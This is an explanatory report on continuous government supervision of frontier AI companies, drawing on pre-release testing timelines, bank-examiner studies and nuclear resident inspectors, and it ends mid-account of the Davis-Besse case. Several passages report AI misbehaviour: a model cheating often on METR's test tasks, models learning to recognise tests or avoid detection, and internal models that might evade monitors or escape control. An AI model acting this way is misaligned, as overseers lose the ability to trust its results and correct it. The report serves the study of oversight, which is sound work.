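# Continuous supervision inside AI companies as an alternative to a single review before release

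## Why a single review before release is thought too short, and what standing supervision is

Continuous supervision of AI companies is a proposed form of government oversight. Officials with a legal right to non-public information would follow a company's work throughout the year, much as bank examiners follow the largest banks and resident inspectors follow nuclear power plants. Most outside checks on AI are now pre-release reviews, in which outsiders examine a finished model once, before the developer releases it. These reviews last days or weeks. Critics say this is too short to examine a model properly, and their objection has become a main argument for continuous supervision.

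### The life of a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models with software that processes huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until the model predicts the data well. Further training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that uses software tools to carry out long tasks. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that people can test or use, and the one customers get may differ from the one outside testers saw.

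A developer's own staff use a model before its release to write code, run experiments and build the next model. A review timed to the public release can come too late for this internal deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has a separate section on it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes a separate wait before internal deployment. The developer would file a fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, partly because some problems of more capable models take longer to surface, such as those that appear only in long tasks or in large groups of agents.

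Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests through an app or an API, an interface for other companies' software, so they can change or withdraw the model after release. A developer that publishes open weights gives up that option, since anyone may already have a copy. Developers also update models after release, and some updates are large enough to need new safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for example, is a full safety report on an October update to two existing models.

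The pre-release review takes place near the end of training, when the company has a nearly finished checkpoint and is preparing for release. Testers usually work through an API, and the developer may also answer a questionnaire or let them interview staff. The nonprofit evaluator METR has done many such reviews. For Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model of September 2026, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and one interview, and ran a few tests of its own. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card.

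### How long the reviews last

The US government set up its own pre-release review on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies run a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note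 from the government-affairs firm BGR.

It is hard to tell how the agencies use the 30 days. The White House had finalised the framework by early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026) but still had not published it on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside can catch errors.

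More is public about other testers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the access periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table gives a selection from 2025 and 2026. Its last two rows come from METR's reports on Mythos 5.1 and, three weeks later, on Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) again had ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5.

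| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
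| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

These are only the cases where someone disclosed the length, so they may not be typical. Still, every one is shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as the appropriate minimum for most serious risks. That minimum is about as long as the American maximum. A developer can also decline to allow a testing period at all. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, would not get the two companies' new models.

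Reviews in older industries can take years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission received the application for NuScale's small reactor design at the end of 2016 and certified the design in January 2023. Boeing applied for certification of its 787 airliner in 2003 and obtained it in 2011.

Testers cannot always complete an assessment in a week or two. Apollo Research, another evaluation group, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it wanted would have taken a significant amount of time. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one without more hard tasks.

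In the same month, METR (2026) reported two estimates of the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often on the test tasks that the estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 when it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither number. It was somewhat reassured by how open the misbehaviour was, since OpenAI had evidently been able to catch it. A later model that misbehaved less might be safer, or might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that which explanation is right would be "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because doing so takes deep access to internal systems.

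Only Apollo's problem was clearly a lack of time. METR lacked hard enough tests in one case and sufficient access in the other, and extra weeks with an API would have done little to improve its access. Complaints about the short review window often fail to distinguish these problems, although solving one may not solve the others.

### What supervision is

The legal scholar Peter Wills has made the fullest case for treating AI companies somewhat as governments treat banks. His paper *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as public servants having strong powers to gather non-public information and discretion over how to act on it. Supervisors need not open a formal investigation to read internal documents, sit in on meetings or question employees at any level. They might offer informal advice about a small problem, demand a change in practice over a larger one,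 and delay a product or begin enforcement if the danger is serious.

Wills proposes that the legislature prohibit certain AI activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would file regular reports, and supervisors could then ask for more about whatever worried them, including models used inside the company that the public does not know about. In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision in an industry only where it can achieve a goal that no other kind of regulation can, and where that goal matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion.

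By this definition, METR's reviews are not supervision, however good they are, because METR works under agreements with developers and cannot order a company to do anything. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Michael Bennett, who builds on Wills, separates three things that the idea of an inspector in the building tends to merge. The first is supervision itself, in Wills's sense. The second is continuousness, or how often information flows from the company to the regulator. At the low end, a regulator looks only when something happens, such as the release of a new product. Further up, the company sends reports every quarter, week or day, software monitors streams of company data, and officials make unscheduled inquiries and meet staff from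 the board down to the specialists. Bennett expects supervision to combine constant light monitoring with occasional deep examinations of particular topics. The third is dedication, or how much attention one firm gets. A dedicated team stays with the same company for years and comes to know its technology, habits and key people.

A regulator can monitor firms in real time without involving a supervisor. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body in the United States, does this with software that looks for market manipulation in reports of every securities transaction. Bennett warns against regarding this as the most intense or continuous form of monitoring, because such software handles only standardised data. It will miss what an official might learn by asking a manager how the firm became comfortable with a decision.

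Bennett treats basing supervisors at the company as optional, a practical choice and the extreme form of dedicated supervision. It makes sense at a nuclear plant, where the dangerous processes are physical. In banking, one US regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, tends to keep staff permanently at the banks, while British regulators mostly do not. He expects AI to resemble banking, except that close examination of a model's weights and inner workings should probably happen on company premises for security reasons.

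Standing supervision is both continuous and dedicated. It is expensive, and Bennett thinks it worthwhile only where accidents would be very damaging and there are few firms. He counts three to six American companies at the frontier. He concedes that the analogy with banks and nuclear plants has a weakness, because those industries have agreed measures of risk, whereas AI has no agreed measure of a model's safety. He takes this as a reason to prefer flexible supervisors to fixed rules, though it also leaves those supervisors with less to judge by.

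### The argument in steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case for standing supervision over a single review runs as follows.

1. **The review window is short because release ends it.** A finished model earns nothing from customers until they can use it, so each extra week of testing costs the developer money and perhaps its lead. After release, a review meant to inform that decision has come too late. The access periods in the table bear on this premise. So does evidence about other limits on testers, such as a lack of staff or of hard enough tests.

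2. **Supervisors present all year need not wait for the window to open.** They can learn the company's systems, prepare tests and look at early checkpoints while training continues. The daily work of bank examiners and nuclear inspectors is relevant here, as is the experience of embedded evaluators, outside assessors working inside AI companies under contract, whom several companies' pledges of September 2026 concern. A further question is how well an early checkpoint stands in for the final model. METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, some weeks before the summary appeared in November.

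3. **Much of the risk arises outside the window.** Bennett expects the most serious dangers to come from models that companies use internally for AI research, which might undermine the safety of their successors or escape the company's control. Thieves might also steal them. Other trouble appears after release, as customers find new uses and developers issue updates. Records of incidents bear on this premise, and so does aviation's long practice of correcting aircraft already in service. One recent sign comes from Anthropic, which in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

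4. **Standing supervision therefore sees more of the risk than a single review does.** The most direct test is to compare what the same people learn with little access and with a great deal. METR's brief review of Mythos 5.2 has such a counterpart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on far more internal information. Research on banks under closer and lighter supervision offers another comparison.

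### Replacing the review or adding to it

Some people who accept this argument want supervision to replace the pre-release review. Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, comes close to this position. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) thinks that requiring safety tests before release is unlikely to work because the risks are so varied, a model has many uses and development is fast. He would instead require developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, which a government body could see in confidence. He sees merit in officials who, like bank examiners, stay engaged and can require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis.

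Koonin does not expect much from the exchange. Banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which gives their supervisors leverage. An AI company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or publish its model weights, and the supervisors would have no authority over developers in other countries to begin with. He hopes for visibility and accountability within one country.

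Others want supervision in addition to the review, and some proposals formally combine the two. Wills's proposal would allow this, because its supervisors may evaluate a product before it goes on sale and delay its launch. They could then draw on months of prior knowledge in the review, and the same officials would still be there when the AI model changed.

If the four steps hold, they support adding supervision, but dropping the review requires a further premise, that supervisors could also supply everything a fixed review contributes. This is doubtful at least where the review ends in a required approval. A model then stays unreleased until an official approves it, whereas with supervision alone, release goes ahead unless an official notices a problem and decides to step in.

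## Bank examiners: how they work inside large banks and what difference they make

If a company can sell a model unless an official objects, much depends on whether officials notice trouble in time and whether companies behave differently when watched. Banking is a good place to check both. US government examiners have inspected banks since the 1860s and now work at the largest ones year-round. Economists have measured how banks respond when supervisors give them more attention or suddenly give them less.

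### The legal right to look

Two federal agencies do most of the supervision at the largest US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which hold a federal charter. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks. A group such as JPMorgan Chase therefore answers to both.

Federal law (12 U.S.C. 481) lets OCC examiners examine all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers and agents under oath. They do not need to suspect wrongdoing first. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 separately lets the Federal Reserve collect information and issue orders.

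*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), by economists and officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the fullest public account of how examiners use these powers. It describes the supervision of the largest firms in the New York district, with staff data that end in 2014. The New York Fed's teams could request any report or data that a firm produced, and they regularly had access to its internal reporting systems. METR had no comparable access for its review of Claude Mythos 5.1.

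### One supervisory year

In 2014, the New York Fed's team for each of these firms had 8 to 21 members, with an average of 12. An average of nine specialists per firm worked alongside them on particular risks, such as borrowers defaulting or the bank running short of cash. A typical firm therefore had about 20 people from this one agency. The team's leader dealt with the chief executive and the board, and stayed for an average of only 2.3 years. Other members followed the firm's finances, its main lines of business, or its governance and operations.

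Before 2011, risk specialists at the New York Fed mostly moved from bank to bank, one project at a time. The New York Fed changed this after the 2008 financial crisis because it wanted supervisors to understand how a firm made its money as well as how it controlled its risks. The share of risk staff who spent at least two-thirds of their time on a single firm rose from under 5 percent to more than 30 percent.

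At the start of each year, the team identifies the main risks facing the bank, and its leader proposes a plan for what to monitor and what to examine in depth. A committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve sets the final priorities and reconsiders them twice a year. The bank does not see the plan. Ideally the plan leaves time for surprises, although teams often have more work they could do than people to do it.

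Supervisors then spend much of the year reading and in meetings. The bank sends them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on its performance, risks and internal controls. They are particularly interested in the reports that the bank's own managers and directors receive, because these show what the decision makers knew. No team can study all this material in detail, so its members look mainly for changes. They also ask several people at the bank the same question, since inconsistent answers may point to a problem.

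If one of the bank's trading businesses is growing unusually fast, the examiners might ask for extra data, hold longer meetings with the managers and test a few transactions. The New York Fed calls this "enhanced continuous monitoring", and its teams often prefer it to a formal examination because it is more flexible and can be quicker. In a formal examination, the examiners send a letter announcing the subject and requesting information, write a memo on the questions and procedures, and document their conclusions. They then present the results to the bank at a meeting and send a written report. Other officials review the work at each stage.

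In 2014, routine monitoring took up roughly 60 percent of staff time on the largest firms, including miscellaneous activities that the New York Fed counted with it. Formal examinations of single firms took 13 percent, enhanced monitoring took 11 percent, and large programmes covering many firms at once took the remaining 16 percent. Using a broader definition of multi-firm work, Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that about half of the teams' work involved more than one firm.

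#### Horizontal examinations and stress tests

In a horizontal examination, supervisors ask the same question at several banks. They may find that a practice is unusual even though it looks normal to a team that knows only one bank. They may also find that many banks are exposed to the same risk.

The best-known horizontal programme is the annual stress test. The Federal Reserve writes a scenario for a severe recession, including figures for unemployment and house prices, and estimates whether each bank would still have enough capital afterwards. Capital is funding from shareholders and retained profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. In 2016, 33 firms went through the accompanying review of capital planning. If the Federal Reserve objected to a firm's plan, it could restrict dividends and share buybacks. Since 2020, it has instead used the stress-test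 results to help set each large bank's capital requirement. Other horizontal programmes have examined whether banks have enough cash and whether they could fail in an orderly way.

An AI supervisor could use the same method, asking every frontier developer to work through scenarios such as the theft of a model's weights or a model used internally evading its monitors. It could then compare how quickly each company would find out and what it would do next. A bank supervisor can express its results as a single capital figure, but an AI supervisor could not easily do the same with these answers.

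#### Ratings and findings

Once a year, the team summarizes its work in a confidential rating. Under the system that Eisenbach and colleagues describe, a holding company received a grade from 1 (best) to 5, based on its risk management, its financial condition and the danger that its other businesses posed to its banks. The committee considered the largest firms together to keep the grades consistent. A poor grade could limit a firm's mergers and new branches. The Federal Reserve adopted a separate system for the largest firms in 2018, with grades for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls.

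Supervisors can demand corrections before the annual rating by sending written findings to the board of directors or one of its committees. The mildest finding is a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must fix within a reasonable time. A "matter requiring immediate attention" is more urgent, or repeats a criticism the bank has neglected. Both are normally confidential. More serious cases can lead to confidential agreements and then to formal actions, most of them public, such as fines and cease-and-desist orders. The table gives the New York Fed's rounded figures for the largest firms in its district from January 2011 to November 2014.

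| Supervisory action | Number | Average duration if resolved | Average age if still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | 1,340 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | 160 | 1.0 year | 1.8 years |
| Confidential agreement | 20 | no cases listed | 2.3 years |
| Formal action | 20 | 0.5 years | 2.7 years |

About half of the matters requiring attention were still open at the end of the period. Some delay is reasonable, because supervisors want evidence that a fix will last before they close a finding. But this pace would be a serious problem in AI, because a developer that took 1.4 years to correct a weakness in its safety testing might release several models in the meantime.

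### Judging the bank's own risk management

The Federal Reserve leaves banks responsible for finding and managing their own risks. Its supervisors form their own view of a bank's capital and liquidity, but otherwise they mainly check whether the bank has good internal controls. For example, they might check whether a trading desk has limits, whether someone outside the desk enforces them, and whether the board hears about breaches. They also examine individual transactions, usually to test whether these controls work.

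This approach is practical because twenty supervisors cannot redo the work of a bank with 200,000 employees, but they can find out whether the bank has people whose job is to look for trouble and whether anyone listens to them.

At an AI developer, an examiner would begin with the company's own safety process, asking which tests a model must pass before staff can use it internally, who can delay a release, and whether that person has ever done so. The examiner could compare the safety team's original report with the version that reached the chief executive, or ask several engineers separately how they would respond to a warning from the monitoring system. If a test result seemed surprisingly good, the examiner might repeat the test, much as a bank examiner opens a loan file.

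Examining an AI developer's processes would catch carelessness and pressure on the safety team to play down bad news, but it would be less likely to reveal risks the developer doesn't know about. A bank can estimate its mortgage losses from decades of defaults, so a sound process has reliable data to work with. An AI developer can have conscientious staff, complete records and an attentive board and still rely on a test that its models have learned to recognise. An examiner who looked only at the process would find nothing wrong. AI supervisors would therefore probably need to do more of their own testing than bank supervisors do, and to employ people who can do it.

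### Desks inside the bank or visits from outside

The New York Fed's teams used to work inside the banks, as the OCC's resident examiners do, usually in a separate area that the bank provided. For about a decade they spent roughly 90 percent of their hours on site. By 2014 that share had fallen to about 55 percent, and the New York Fed was moving the teams permanently to its own offices.

Working inside the bank had given the teams easy access to its senior managers and computer systems, but better remote access made being there less important for using the systems. The New York Fed also expected supervisors in a shared office to exchange information more easily and stay more independent of the banks. The OCC was also concerned about independence. Its 2013 report, quoted by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, warned that examiners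 who stay at one institution for many years "may get stale".

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, generally works from its own offices. Its staff study a bank's data, meet its managers and directors, and visit to review particular subjects. For more depth, they can require a report from an outside expert under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, usually at the bank's expense.

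A resident examiner is more likely to hear about a problem in conversation, before anyone has written it down. The British system makes it easier to call in specialists for one difficult question, but they arrive only after a supervisor has thought to ask it. In AI, few people have the technical skills and much of the evidence is already on computers, so a small permanent team with the power to commission outside experts might be easier to staff than a full resident team.

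### What changes when supervisors pay more or less attention

Supervisors spend the most time at large and troubled banks, so comparing closely supervised banks with others could make supervision look harmful even if it helps. To measure its effect, economists have looked for cases in which a bank received more or less attention for reasons unrelated to its own condition.

#### More hours at similar banks

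*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses differences between Federal Reserve districts. Each of the Federal Reserve's twelve regional banks supervises the holding companies in its own district, whose boundaries go back to the Federal Reserve Act of 1913. Banking has since grown much more in some districts than in others, so a medium-sized bank may be among the largest in its district while a similar bank elsewhere ranks much lower.

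Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 show that the top banks in a district, roughly the five largest, received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity, performance and rating would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The top-ranked banks' ratios of non-performing loans (loans that borrowers have stopped repaying properly) were about 15 to 25 percent lower. The researchers estimate that 20 percent more supervisory hours are associated with 9 to 10 percent less volatile earnings, which they equate, in terms of default risk, with 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital. The benefit was greater in downturns, and they found no loss of profitability or significant slowdown in growth.

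Rank may also affect a bank in ways unrelated to supervision. A leading bank may have a stronger position in its local market, for instance, and Hirtle and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out every such difference. They also cannot tell which of the supervisors' activities helped. The sample excludes the very largest banks, which have the most intensive supervision, because no comparable banks have a lower rank.

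#### When the supervisors left

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which traditionally took deposits and lent money for homes, provide a sharper test. In 1983, the regional body that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 thrifts, and supervision did not return to normal for about two years.

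*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered thrifts in this district with those elsewhere in the country, before and after the move. All had to follow the same federal rules. In the district that had lost its supervisors, risky property investments rose by an extra 3.5 to 5 percentage points of total assets on average, and by more than 7 points at the end of 1985. The thrifts there also grew 15 to 21 percent more than those elsewhere.

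These thrifts' reported capital ratios improved slightly in the same period, but only because of accounting devices. In one calculation, core capital excluding these devices fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to thrifts elsewhere. Someone who read only the headline ratio would have thought the thrifts were becoming safer. This supports the claim that regulators need to look behind standard reports, and the same would apply to an AI developer's published test scores.

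In early 1986, other districts agreed to send 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive work. The extra risk stopped growing, even though the visitors had no previous knowledge of the thrifts.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the public insurance fund. They reached the number of failures indirectly, by working out how much each kind of risky asset had raised the odds of failure at thrifts in other districts and applying the result to the extra risk in this one. Failing thrifts in the district were also about three times as likely to have had too little capital a year earlier, which suggests that weak supervision had let them stay open longer.

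The district produced a lot of oil, so falling oil prices could have caused the increase in risk-taking. To test this, Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas, which was in the district, with neighbouring Missouri, which was not. Oil was similarly unimportant in both states, and they still found more risk-taking in Arkansas. Similar commercial banks in the affected district had different supervisors and showed no such change.

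This is strong evidence that supervision had an effect. It is less helpful for judging how much supervision is enough, because the district went from a normal staff to almost none soon after Congress had allowed thrifts to enter riskier businesses.

#### When the nearest office closed

Smaller changes also seem to matter. The OCC sometimes closes a field office because a larger office nearby has lost work, which leaves the banks it supervised with a more distant supervisor. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, compared these banks with others in the same metropolitan area. After a closure, the ratio of capital to assets fell by about 3.7 percent of its previous level, and dividends rose by 10 percent more than at other banks. Failures increased slightly two to three years later, by 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points per quarter. When a new office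 opened nearby, banks held more capital.

Lim and colleagues studied local office closures at three federal agencies between 2002 and 2013. Affected banks increased their lending by 6 to 10 percent, especially in riskier areas such as commercial property. Those that had lost their local office before the 2008 crisis were more likely to fail during it. These results suggest that being close to a bank did not mainly make supervisors too friendly with it. If it had, the banks should have become safer when the supervisors moved away.

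Lim and colleagues deliberately chose community banks, which have travelling examiners instead of resident ones, and studied a change in the length of the examiners' journey. Their results therefore don't support putting examiners inside a company.

#### Inspectors in the loan files

In 2012 and 2013, during the European debt crisis, the Portuguese central bank organised more intrusive special inspections of the eight largest banking groups under an international rescue programme. About 58 of its employees and 289 outside auditors went through individual loan files and could talk to the borrowers. The work took 153,000 hours and cost perhaps €10 million.

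*On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, by Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, examined how on-site inspections affected lending to "zombie" firms, which could not survive without fresh credit. Banks often keep lending to such firms because a default would force them to admit a loss. The study compared inspected and uninspected banks, zombie and healthy firms, and lending before and after the inspections. An inspected bank became about four percentage points less likely to refinance a zombie firm, a 20 percent drop from the usual rate. Within a year, zombie firms whose banks had been inspected were one to two percentage points more likely to default.

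The first of the two inspections covered only construction, property and closely related businesses, and banks cut their zombie lending only in those sectors. Bonfim and colleagues conclude that the inspections worked by forcing banks to recognise particular losses, and did not make them more careful in general.

This result is mixed evidence for continuous supervision. The central bank already supervised the banks regularly, yet it took a special campaign with hundreds of auditors to change their behaviour, so an occasional deep inspection may achieve something that routine monitoring does not. But the banks improved only in the areas the inspectors had examined, so someone has to keep choosing the right subjects. If AI behaved like Portuguese lending, a thorough inspection of a developer's protection against biological misuse would not improve its control of internal agents.

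### From bad loans to rare disasters

Together, these studies make it likely that supervision reduces ordinary risk-taking, which they measure by bad lending, thin capital, unstable earnings and sometimes failure. Hirtle and colleagues say failures are too rare to study directly, especially among the largest banks, so they use other signs of risk.

Such signs are informative in banking because many banks have failed, and researchers know what their accounts looked like beforehand. About 26 percent of the thrifts outside the affected district failed in the period that Kandrac and Schlusche studied, so they could estimate how many failures to expect from risky loans. Nobody can make a similar calculation for a catastrophe caused by AI. Fewer minor incidents at supervised developers would be encouraging, but no one could say how much the chance of a catastrophe had fallen.

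Waiting for results would not help much either. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, and supervision would cut this to 0.5 percent. Over ten years, the chance of no disaster is about 61 percent without supervision and 78 percent with it. A decade without a disaster is the most likely outcome in both cases, so it would be weak evidence that supervision had worked, even though halving the risk would be a great achievement.

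Bank supervision also did not prevent some of the largest failures. Standing teams were in place before the 2008 crisis, and supervisors were watching Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse before both collapsed in 2023. Supervision may still be useful, since nobody knows how many other banks it saved, but the average effects found in the studies do not rule out occasional disasters.

### The US cutbacks of 2025 and 2026

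US agencies were reducing bank supervision while some writers were proposing it as a model for AI. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve told its staff that it would cut its supervision and regulation division in Washington by about 30 percent by the end of 2026, measured by number of staff. The division oversees the work of the regional Reserve Banks, which employ the examiners.

The agencies also moved to narrow what examiners may criticise. In October 2025, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed to limit matters requiring attention largely to violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve gave its supervisors similar instructions that autumn. Officials argued that examiners had spent too much effort on procedures and paperwork and too little on serious financial risks.

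The New York Fed's own figures give this some support. In late 2014 it had about 660 matters requiring attention open at roughly a dozen firms, or more than 50 per firm. A board that receives so many criticisms may struggle to tell which are important. The objection to making examiners wait for likely financial harm is that weak controls usually come before losses, so by then the problems may be difficult to fix. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who previously led its supervision, publicly warned against weakening examiners' ability to act early.

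A second proposal from the OCC and the FDIC was to remove "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity will damage a bank, from supervision. The agencies argued that it was subjective and that examiners could use it to push banks into dropping lawful but unpopular customers. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, opposes the change in its *Comment on Proposed Rule* because it believes examiners should be free to consider every risk to the banks they supervise.

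From January 2026, the OCC also stopped requiring examiners at smaller (community) banks to complete a fixed list of tasks beyond those required by law. Examiners now decide how much to do based on each bank's size and risk. The OCC said it wanted to reduce the burden on low-risk banks. The law still requires regular full examinations.

The research gives some reason for concern about these changes but does not predict their effects. The thrift supervisors in Little Rock lost more than three-quarters of their colleagues, including nearly everyone who visited thrifts, whereas the Federal Reserve planned a gradual cut at headquarters. The findings of Hirtle and colleagues are more relevant here because they suggest that even moderate differences in supervisors' hours affect how much risk a bank takes.

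A rule that limits findings to probable financial harm would be particularly awkward for AI supervision. Before an accident, a supervisor at a frontier developer would have few losses to cite. It could mostly criticise weak tests, missing records and warnings that nobody followed up. US bank examiners now have instructions to treat procedural faults of this kind as less important.

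## Inspectors stationed at nuclear plants and aircraft factories

Bank examiners could move out of the banks because most of what they examine is stored on computers. An inspector at a nuclear plant or an aircraft factory also has to check physical things, such as whether a valve is open or a bolt is in place, and the written records may be wrong or missing. Government inspectors have worked on site in both industries for decades. In each industry, a serious danger developed while inspectors were there, and investigators later worked out what the inspectors had seen and missed.

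### Two inspectors at every plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial reactors. Its predecessor tried placing inspectors at plants in 1974, and the NRC sent out its first 20 resident inspectors in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident sped up the programme's expansion, although at first it also drew staff away. NRC figures from that September show 40 inspectors on site instead of the planned 49. By 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors, and today each plant has at least two.

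A staff paper, NRC (1997), gives three purposes for the programme: better knowledge of conditions at the plants, independent checks on the companies' performance and a faster response to incidents. A plant's reports cover only what its staff noticed and thought worth writing down. An inspector walking through the plant may notice something else, or find that a report is wrong.

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires companies that run nuclear plants to give resident inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and radiation rules. Employees may not warn each other that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

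A resident inspector usually starts the day in the control room, reading the operators' log and asking about alarms or broken equipment. The resident then reads the problems that plant staff have reported since the day before and often sits in on the managers' morning meeting. Over the week, residents tour the buildings and watch operators test equipment, sometimes at night or at the weekend. Written procedures set which subjects to check and how many examples of each, but residents choose many of the examples themselves. Specialists from regional offices visit to examine subjects such as radiation protection.

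### How an observation gets a colour

Since 2000, the NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process to decide how much an inspector's observation matters. The inspector first asks whether the company failed to meet a requirement or standard that it could reasonably have met. If the failure is more than minor, inspectors and risk analysts estimate how much it raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, and the NRC assigns it a colour based on that estimate.

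| Colour | Safety significance | Added chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | very low | less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | low to moderate | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | high | more than 1 in 10,000 |

Security and emergency planning do not fit this calculation, so they have separate rules. The company fixes green findings through its own repair system. Findings with a worse colour bring extra inspections, and the company can dispute the colour before it becomes final. The NRC also assigns colours to statistics that the plants report every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

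The scale lets the NRC compare a faulty pump in Ohio with a poorly trained crew in Georgia. It is less useful when an inspector notices something odd but no one can identify a failure. There is then nothing to assign a colour to, and the observation is pursued only if the inspector mentions it to someone who understands it.

### Rust at Davis-Besse

The reactor at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, has a thick steel lid called the reactor head. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through it and hold the control rod equipment. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can eat away ordinary steel if it leaks and collects there. On March 5, 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles found a cavity in the head covering 20 to 30 square inches. The acid had gone through all 6.63 inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining that was not designed to hold back the pressure. The workers found the cavity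 by chance, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

The residents could not normally see the head, which is inside the containment building and under insulation, but they had seen signs of trouble. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, one resident saw a picture of rust and boric acid on the head. Congress's audit agency, GAO, reprinted the picture in its 2004 report. Boric acid was also clogging the plant's air monitors. GAO concluded that the inspectors did not know how serious these signs could be and so did not fully report them to colleagues, some of whom might have understood. The boric acid had a fairly harmless explanation, because joints above the head had leaked before, but the rust was harder to explain that way because it suggested that steel was dissolving somewhere.

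Other NRC staff were already worried about cracked nozzles, and in 2001 they pressed Davis-Besse to shut down early so that workers could look for cracks. But nobody combined what these staff knew about the cracking with what the resident inspectors knew about the rust.

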